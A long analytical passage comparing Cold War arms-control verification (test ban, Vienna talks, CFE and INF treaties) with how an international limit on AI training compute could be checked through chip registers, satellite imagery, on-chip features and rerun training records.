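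Khrushchev often maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union in a relatively weak position. His suspicion had some basis, since American officials also valued inspection as a way of opening up Soviet society. The first inspection was probably a much bigger concession for the Soviet leadership than the fourth or fifth.

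### Leaving out the underground tests

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the Arms Control Association, he did so because such a ban would avoid the question of inspections. The United States had suggested a limited ban several times since 1959, and he had always refused. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and completed the treaty in ten days.

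The demand for verification narrowed the agreement but did not prevent it. The treaty covered atmospheric tests, which governments could detect from outside the testing country, and left out only underground tests, for which the Americans had wanted inspectors.

Verification may not have been the only obstacle to a complete ban. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". That objection would have applied even to a perfectly verifiable ban. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, accepted some risk of cheating because he thought a world without a test ban would be more dangerous. But the Senate had to approve any treaty, and the Chiefs' opposition could have led it to refuse.

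New American seismic data also contributed to the deadlock. The United States presented the data soon after the talks began, and they suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought in 1958. Burr and Montford note that this turned out to be wrong. Negotiators who insist on a tested method before signing still have to decide what to do when the test results change.

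### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union, began talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in central Europe. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops. It also wanted the two to agree on how many soldiers the Pact had before either withdrew any.

In June 1976 the Pact declared about 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO estimated roughly 960,000, about 155,000 more. The alliances disagreed partly about whom to count, since some Eastern soldiers did work that civilians did in the West.

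| | By the Pact's count | By NATO's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pact ground troops in 1976 | 805,000 | 960,000 |
| Withdrawal needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | 260,000 |
| Withdrawal under a 10 per cent cut | 80,500 | 96,000 |
| Troops left if 105,000 withdraw | 700,000 | 855,000 |

If the Pact had withdrawn 105,000 soldiers, it would have said it had reached the ceiling, and NATO would have said the Pact was still 155,000 over. The baseline also affected which proposal looked fair. NATO had a little under 800,000 ground troops. By the Pact's count, the two alliances were almost equal and could reasonably make equal cuts, but by NATO's count, the Pact had to make a much larger cut. Neither side could accept the other's figure without also conceding on the size of the cuts.

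Even a ceiling of 700,000 depended on the baseline here, because nobody had a good way to count the soldiers who stayed. Observers at railway stations and border crossings could count those who left, and then work out the rest:

troops remaining = troops at the start − troops withdrawn

An error of 155,000 in the first number would produce the same error in the result, so NATO's insistence on agreed figures was reasonable as long as it could only watch the exits.

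In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before any withdrawal. It proposed a small first withdrawal of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, and asked for about 30 inspections a year instead. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

This makes it hard to blame the lack of a treaty on the dispute over figures alone. NATO governments had also entered the talks partly to discourage the US Congress from bringing American soldiers home without any Soviet withdrawal in return. The talks served that purpose whether or not they produced a treaty.

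### A ceiling on tanks

New talks began in March 1989, covering weapons instead of soldiers and the whole of Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. The two alliances still disagreed about the numbers. In late 1988 NATO had counted about 16,000 tanks on its own side and 51,500 on the Pact's. Two months later the Pact counted about 31,000 for NATO and 59,000 for itself. They used different counting rules, but were still far apart on how many tanks NATO had.

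Twenty-two states nevertheless signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 19 November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks and also capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

Suppose an alliance says it has 30,000 tanks, but its rival believes it has 35,000. If they agree on a cut of one third, the alliance should keep 20,000 tanks by its own count or about 23,300 by its rival's. If they instead agree on a ceiling of 20,000, the alliance has to get rid of either 10,000 or 15,000 tanks, but the two sides can sign without settling which. Inspectors can count the remaining tanks later, because a tank in a depot is much easier to count than a soldier who may be on leave.

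The starting figure still matters to the inspectors. If the alliance had 35,000 tanks, hid 5,000 and destroyed 10,000 in front of witnesses, it would appear to have 20,000 left but actually have 25,000. The ceiling let the negotiators leave the disagreement over the starting figure to the inspectors, who then had to look for hidden tanks without knowing whether there were any.

The treaty required each state to declare its weapons and where it kept them. Inspectors could not check these declarations until the treaty took effect provisionally in July 1992, 20 months after the signing. Until then, other governments had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Inspectors then had 120 days to compare the declarations with what they found.

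The Soviet Union declared fewer weapons than Western governments expected. Before the signing, it had moved more than 50,000 weapons, including some 16,000 tanks, east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was legal, but the limit was meant to make armies smaller, and part of its effect was only to relocate their weapons. The Soviet government also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their weapons no longer counted.

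Western governments held up ratification of the treaty. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the disputed weapons and promised to destroy or convert 14,500 others east of the Urals. By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted about 50,000 weapons under the treaty. The early Soviet moves suggest that a party can gain as much from the time before signing as from the time between signing and inspection. A baseline date well before the signing would have made such gains harder.

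### The missiles at the factory gate

The American and Soviet treaty of December 1987 on intermediate-range missiles started the commitment and the checks at nearly the same time. When they signed, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, so neither side had to admit inspectors before the other was legally bound. Inspectors began checking the lists a month later and finished this first round by the end of August. The governments had three years to destroy the missiles, so each could check the other's list before it had to destroy most of its own.

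The negotiators had first had to find inspections that both sides could live with. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the United States initially proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have been able to visit secret American plants. (This supports the more innocent explanation for the American retreat that Chayes and Chayes describe.)

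The Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 missile also made the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from outside. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish the two without revealing the technical details of the permitted missile. Both governments knew these limited inspections might miss some violations, but they thought the chance of detection was high enough.

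The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019, so the checks at the start did not protect the treaty indefinitely.

### Enough to reassure but not enough to endanger

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because verifying compliance can endanger the inspected state. A state will accept a limit only if it expects to catch the other side cheating, but inspectors who look for forbidden weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. If the inspections needed for reassurance reveal too much, the inspected state is safer without an agreement.

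Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. *G* is the gain from becoming armed compared with being caught and punished. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that the watching state can offer in return for compliance. As before, δ is the weight of the next period relative to this one. The arming state will comply if

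δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is its expected loss from arming, and the right side is its expected gain. It loses its share of the savings if it is caught trying to arm or if it succeeds, since everyone can see when it has succeeded. If δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *k* = 2, *G* = 60 and *S* = 10, the right side is 3.7 and τ must be at least 0.32, so inspectors need to detect about one in three attempts in each period.

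This is the lower edge of a window. The upper edge is the point at which the inspectors would learn so much that the watching state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. Suppose that happens once τ exceeds 0.5. Any inspections that detect between 32 and 50 per cent of attempts would then work. If new technology raised *G* to 80, the minimum would rise to about 0.54 and the window would close. (The full model also allows for what inspections do to each side's prospects after a breakdown, which this example leaves out.)

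Coe and Vaynman point out that a state cheating on a limit of zero nuclear weapons would change the balance of power far more than one cheating on a limit of a hundred. In their model, a ban therefore needs closer monitoring than a ceiling, even though each violation of a ban is easier to recognise.

They test the model on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, they found none.

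Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because it did not want others to learn how few supplies it had. France wanted inspection because it feared Germany. The powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could track, but reached no agreement on armies or air forces.

A 1964 proposal to freeze the number of missiles failed, but the SALT I agreements of 1972 succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Satellites could detect launchers better than the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers. As with the 1963 test ban, governments that insisted on verification limited what they could already monitor.

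### What the model leaves out

In the model, each government is a single decision-maker that will accept any agreement that leaves it better off. The Joint Chiefs of 1963 do not fit this well, since they wanted to go on testing for its own sake. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before the design of the checks matters much.

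The evidence also comes largely from what officials said about the dangers of inspection, and officials who dislike an agreement have reason to exaggerate them. The Soviet military had long warned that inspectors would discover secrets. By 1987 the political leadership had decided that the generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Agreement became possible partly because different people were judging the danger, which the model does not explain. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that uncertainty caused by political change can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, 'Enemies in Agreement'" (2026).

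Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of military spending over two centuries. This shows that their cases were important, but not that fear of exposure caused all of that spending. In their model, monitoring is available as soon as the inspected state opens up. Because the model leaves out the time needed to build instruments or train inspectors, it can help identify checks that two governments might accept, but not whether they should build them before signing.

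### Obstacle or excuse

A government's behavior once its demand for verification is met or becomes unnecessary helps show whether verification was the real obstacle. Kennedy's record is reasonably good evidence that it was. He kept lowering the number of inspections he demanded, and he signed quickly once a treaty needed none. The missile negotiations of 1987 also support this, since the two sides reached agreement soon after they found inspections that both could accept.

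The Joint Chiefs do not pass this test, because no number of inspections would have answered their main objection. By 1974 the roles had partly reversed. Ifft recalls that the Soviet Union was pressing for a complete ban while the United States resisted, citing verification and the need to keep its stockpile reliable. Better seismometers could have answered only the concern about verification.

The Vienna talks are harder to classify. NATO had good reason to want agreed figures, but when it dropped that demand, the Pact objected to the inspections NATO wanted instead. After Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, the two alliances restarted talks and agreed on much larger cuts within two years. The dispute over figures was real, but governments that were in no hurry could leave it unresolved for a long time.

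Refusing inspection is no better evidence of bad faith than demanding it. Iraq had no forbidden weapons left to hide in 2003, and Khrushchev seems to have feared that inspectors would reveal Soviet weakness. Asking a government which checks would satisfy it, and why, is more useful. Dean could answer with a rule, one inspection for every five unidentified events, and Soviet scientists could dispute his count. Kuznetsov would not say why two or three inspections were enough, so the Americans had nothing to test or bargain over except the number.

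## How well a limit on computing could be checked today

Two governments that wanted to limit the computing used for AI would have to decide what to count. They could count the chips manufacturers make, the chips at known addresses, or the arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Outsiders can already estimate production, and they know where a little under half of the world's AI computing power is. But they have hardly any way to measure operations, the main thing the proposed treaties would limit.

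### Chips made and chips traced to an owner

The most complete public figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, published by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. It covers five large chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and estimates their output from revenue, company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. Because the chips differ in computing power, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's rated top speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

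In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch's data to estimate how much computing might escape an international agreement. They started from 20.2 million advanced AI chips.

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese owners, counted as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other or unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. The figure for China is close to one in a New York Times report, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, that Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A treaty would have to specify the unit, because a government could stay within a quota of 100,000 physical chips and still more than double its computing power by replacing its H100s with TPUv7s. A quota in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but inspectors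 would then have to identify each chip's model as well as count the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. An agency could try to estimate how many were missing by subtracting the chips it had located from those ever made, much as Pakistani engineers calculate the water lost above Guddu, but the same problem would arise. If the agency overestimated production by 5 per cent, it would count as missing a million chips that never existed, and if it underestimated by 5 per cent, it would overlook a million real ones. Most of Epoch's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. Some of these errors cancel in the total, but probably not enough to make the subtraction reliable.

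The manufacturers' own records would be much better. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a few plants could count new chips as they leave.

Chips are harder to follow once companies have sold them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on sellers' disclosures and reports of large purchases, and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, so a baseline that left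 out smuggled chips could understate China's holdings by about a third.

A baseline would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total computing power grows at the same rate, a baseline from a year ago covers only about 40 per cent of what exists now. Governments that took a year to agree on their opening figures would have to count again, unless they had stopped or monitored new deliveries in the meantime.

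### Finding the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that Epoch had identified the sites of about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch has since expanded its search. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its catalogue covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026 and 46 per cent on 3 December, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent for the later figure. Still, a research institute using mostly public sources roughly tripled its coverage within months, so the earlier 15 per cent probably reflected the effort put into searching more than the limit of what can be found.

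Customs records give a rougher estimate for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find and measure a site. They start from news, company statements and earlier research, then look at satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits often give the number and size of the generators. To estimate how much power the computers can use, the analysts count the cooling units:

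power for computers = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

Suppose satellite images show that a site has 20 cooling units, each able to remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. Dividing the total by an overhead of 1.2, to allow for heat from lighting and power supplies, leaves about 25 megawatts for the computers. If each H100-equivalent needs a kilowatt, the site holds about 25,000 of them. Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means between 18 and 35 megawatts, or 18,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents. If a treaty limited the site to 20,000, the images could not show whether it complied.

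Converting power into computing adds another error. Epoch AI credits Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, with about 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts at a Chinese site that uses Huawei's own chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. An analyst who measured the power at Horinger correctly but assumed the chips were like those in Memphis would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

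### What satellites miss

Smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten describe three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
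| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, but their conclusion rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

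Epoch is more cautious about its own catalogue, which it says may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The two figures are about different tasks, because a classifier judges images that someone has already chosen, whereas Epoch has to know where to look. Some large buildings also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

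The number of sites to check also rises steeply as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors making 500 visits a year could see all those above 10 megawatts within three years, but would need 20 to 60 years to see all those above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would help somewhat in finding the large sites, which draw a lot of power day and night, although cryptocurrency mines do the same. In those records, a site using 0.1 megawatts looks like any of millions of medium-sized businesses.

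All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a determined government concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. New construction is easier to spot. Epoch finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the cleared ground is visible to satellites long before any chips arrive. A government that wanted to hide a site would probably do better to use an existing building.

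Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than look for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so finding every large building may not be enough. At declared data centres, they would start with the chip counts and cameras that MIRI considers feasible now.

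It might later be possible to check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers in different places could narrow down its location. But the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by replying from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

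### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Counting chips gives only an upper limit on operations, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they have been available. Outsiders know little more than this limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, based partly on what the developers report about themselves. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts its estimate for OpenAI from the company's own statement that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later. That statement covers capacity, not operations.

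Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could go further. They think any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. The table's entries on exposure are partly inferred from how each method works.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could expose | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip security features | Traces of the chip's own activity | Potentially everything the chip does | Some versions are common, but not yet secure enough |
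| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Parts of the model and its training data | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but they need development |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Little, unless inspectors also repeat the work | Methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | What employees choose to report | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
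| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | What employees know, perhaps including unrelated secrets | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Anything an agency can reach | Already in use, with uncertain results |

On-chip features could leave the smallest margin of error, but they require trust in whoever made the chip. China would have to trust records kept by American-designed chips, and the United States those kept by Huawei's. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a scan of the physical chip with its published design to look for hidden changes. Nobody can yet do this reliably for large numbers of chips, and some older chips may be too insecure to rely on.

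Developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so the traffic between the chips reflects what they are doing. A network tap that both governments had examined would record this traffic, and a small group of computers that both governments trusted would compare it with the declared work. Engineers still need a way to confirm from the traffic that the chips did only that work.

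Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

They also suggest a simpler measure that avoids much of the monitoring. Engineers would put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the connections without seeing any code. Similarly, governments stopped relying on measurements of oil tankers' discharges at sea and required the tankers to have separate ballast tanks.

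The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent. With 10 people it is 18 per cent, so whistleblowing, like satellites, works less well on small projects. A government could also lower both figures by choosing people it considered loyal. Interviews may reveal contradictions in people's accounts. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them.

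Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but other governments cannot easily check their findings because the agencies want to protect their sources. Similarly, when American officials made accusations about Soviet nuclear tests, members of Congress could not see the evidence the officials said they had.

Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the on-chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The trials at Amodo and Lucid Computing help find flaws, but rival governments would probably also want to test the equipment themselves, as American and Soviet scientists did with their instruments in 1988.

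Inspectors who cannot tell what some chips are doing could still ask for them to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes monitoring workable at declared sites. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than counting its operations, just as a ban is easier to check than a limit. But a government would lose the use of those chips, including for work the agreement allowed.

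### Accounting for declared work

Inspectors could also ask a data centre to account for how it had used its chips. The operator would list every job the chips had run, and the inspectors would add up the operations. They would then compare the total with what the chips could have done, using power meters to estimate how busy the chips had been. The site would pass if the unexplained operations were too few for a forbidden training run.

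A high limit on computing is easier to check than a low one. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days it can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors can account for all but 5 per cent of these, about 8 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained. That is nearly eight times a limit of 10²⁴ but less than 1 per cent of a limit of 10²⁷. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.3 per cent of the work, but Baker and colleagues still list the modelling needed to relate power use to computing as unsolved.

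The inspectors would also have to repeat some of the listed jobs to check that they are real. Training a model adjusts it in many small steps. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and record the data and code used between copies. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, start from the saved copy, repeat the steps and check whether they arrived at the next saved copy.

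Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the computing. If a developer divided its record into 10,000 intervals and falsified 5 per cent of them, inspectors who repeated 60 intervals, or 0.6 per cent of the original computing, would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false interval. If the developer falsified only 1 per cent, the chance would fall to 45 per cent, and the inspectors would have to repeat about 300 intervals to raise it to 95 per cent.

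Inspectors who choose a false interval to check may still fail to recognise that it is false. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on AI chips because of rounding, so the inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheat may be able to exploit. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect data and code designed to pass the check. The inspectors would also need the developer's model and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would therefore do the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which they consider very hard to arrange.

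Even a perfect match confirms only the jobs on the list. It does not account for chips at other sites or for time the operator left off the list.

### What the proposed limits would require

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a limit on training. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

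| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Training licensed or monitored above (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They note that some existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

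The time that a group of chips needs to reach a limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of an H100's top speed on paper, this gives the following times.

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
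| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A developer that used its chips twice as efficiently would need half the time.

A government with 10,000 undetected chips could break the lowest limit in about three days, before most inspectors could set out. The same chips would need about eight years to reach the highest limit, 10²⁷ operations, and many would probably wear out first. A search that missed 10,000 chips would therefore be adequate for the highest limit but nearly useless for the lowest.

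A cheat willing to wait a year could reach 10²⁴ operations with about 80 chips, which fit in a shipping container. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 800 chips, with cooling equipment that looks like a hotel's. Reaching 10²⁷ would take about 79,000 chips drawing 79 megawatts, about eight times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites become reliable, though Epoch's warning about sites below 100 megawatts makes detection less certain even at that size. The cheat could instead split the chips among sixteen sites of about 5,000 each, if the sites could train one model together efficiently.

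The lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, is also hard to check with other methods. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to oversee projects using thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a project could be too small for their system and still exceed the limit. One of Scher and Thiergart's isolated groups of 128 chips could reach the limit in about seven and a half months.

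A limit of 10²⁷ operations shifts much of the checking to the largest declared sites. Colossus 2 could reach that limit in about 20 days. Inspectors there could tolerate much larger errors, because the limit would be about 22 per cent of the site's computing capacity over 90 days. Power meters and a partial list of jobs might be enough to rule out a forbidden run at a site that size. Inspectors would still have to watch for developers who combined small amounts of unexplained computing time at many sites.

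Concealed chips remain a risk at the highest limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips may be unaccounted for, and anyone who brought them together could reach 10²⁷ operations in a month. This is unlikely, since the chips probably belong to many different owners and a site that large would be very hard to hide. A hidden site with 100,000 chips is more plausible. It would need about nine and a half months to reach the same total, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies some time to expose it.

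### Why the limit may have to fall

A limit on operations is a substitute for a limit on what AI systems can do, which is harder to define and measure. As training methods and data improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to forbid those capabilities.

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁷ operations and the requirement halves every year. After three years it would take about 1.25 × 10²⁶. A cheat running the chips for a year would then need about 10,000 of them instead of 79,000, and satellites may start to miss a site that small. After ten years the cheat would need fewer than 80 chips. If the requirement fell by two thirds a year, the number needed would drop to 10,000 in less than two years. Nobody knows the future rate, so a government cannot be sure how long today's detection methods would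 be enough.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do. Inspectors at a declared site monitor each chip, so a lower limit does not by itself weaken the monitoring, though inspectors may have more sites to cover. New chips still come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only the technology, not whether governments would admit the inspectors or how the United States and China would check each other's work.

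If inspectors controlled all new production, they would have to worry only about chips that a party hid before the agreement began. Those chips would gradually wear out, but better training methods could more than make up for the loss. If half the chips failed in three years while the computing needed to train a dangerous system fell to an eighth, the remaining chips could train four times as many of these systems a year as the full stock could at the start.

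## In what order a limit on computing could be built

Chips last for years and come from a few suppliers, so counting them is in some ways like counting missiles. The operations they perform are more like river water, because little evidence of the amount remains unless someone measures it at the time. Older agreements on missiles and rivers can therefore help show which checks a limit on computing would need first, but computing differs from both in ways that affect the order.

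### Where the comparisons with missiles and rivers fail

Unlike missiles, chips can be rented in another country and used over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in this way. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless their company is headquartered in the United States.

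Suppose a treaty allowed China 2 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies rented another 500,000 in Malaysia. Inspectors in China could correctly report that the country was within its limit, although its companies were using 25 per cent more than the limit. Negotiators would have to decide whether a chip counts against the country where it is located, that of its owner or that of its renter.

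The comparison with water fails for a different reason. A downstream country can measure the water that arrives, as Bangladesh does at Hardinge Bridge, but a government has nothing comparable to measure when a rival runs a forbidden training job. On the other hand, a developer can keep better evidence of training than anyone can keep of a river's flow. If the developer saves copies of its model during training, inspectors can repeat parts of the work months later, which is impossible with last year's river flow.

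Computing differs from missiles and water most in how fast it changes. A missile built in 1980 was about as destructive in 1987, and a field of rice needs roughly as much water as it did a decade ago. Suppose inspectors miss 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten expect, and total computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year, as quarterly sales have. If inspectors still miss 5 per cent a year later, the chips they miss will have 2.5 times as much computing power. If developers have meanwhile halved the operations needed to train a dangerous system, those chips could train five times as many such systems. A year's delay in building a river gauge leads to about a year of disputed water, but a year's delay in measuring computing also makes the inspectors' job harder in every later year.

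### What governments can do without an agreement

Engineers can test verification equipment without a signed agreement. Amodo's trial system uses network taps and reruns recorded computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on ways to wipe a chip's memory and to infer its activity from its power use.

The H200 is a useful choice because it is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy with an American licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry. A method that works on Nvidia's chips might need new trials on Huawei's, and Chinese engineers would probably have to run those trials or supply the hardware.

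Researchers from rival countries can also work together. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study of what verification between the United States and China could and could not achieve (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They think verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate. Unlike the seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976, they do not seem to have instructions from their governments.

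Suppliers' records are more urgent than the experiments, because engineers can usually run a postponed experiment the next year, while a chip that leaves the factory unrecorded may be impossible to find later.

Rapid growth in computing power makes an old chip count useless, but it also means that a register of new chips would soon cover most of the total. If governments registered every new chip from today, and total computing power kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, unregistered chips would provide 40 per cent of that power after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three. If they started a year later, they would begin with 2.5 times as much unregistered computing power. The older chips would still matter as training methods improved.

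American officials can collect many of these records themselves. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American companies, and an export licence leaves a record of who bought what. But officials cannot see Huawei's order book, and collecting records through export controls may have drawbacks. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, which the American records do not cover, so a rule that helps Washington track chips this year could later increase the number it cannot track.

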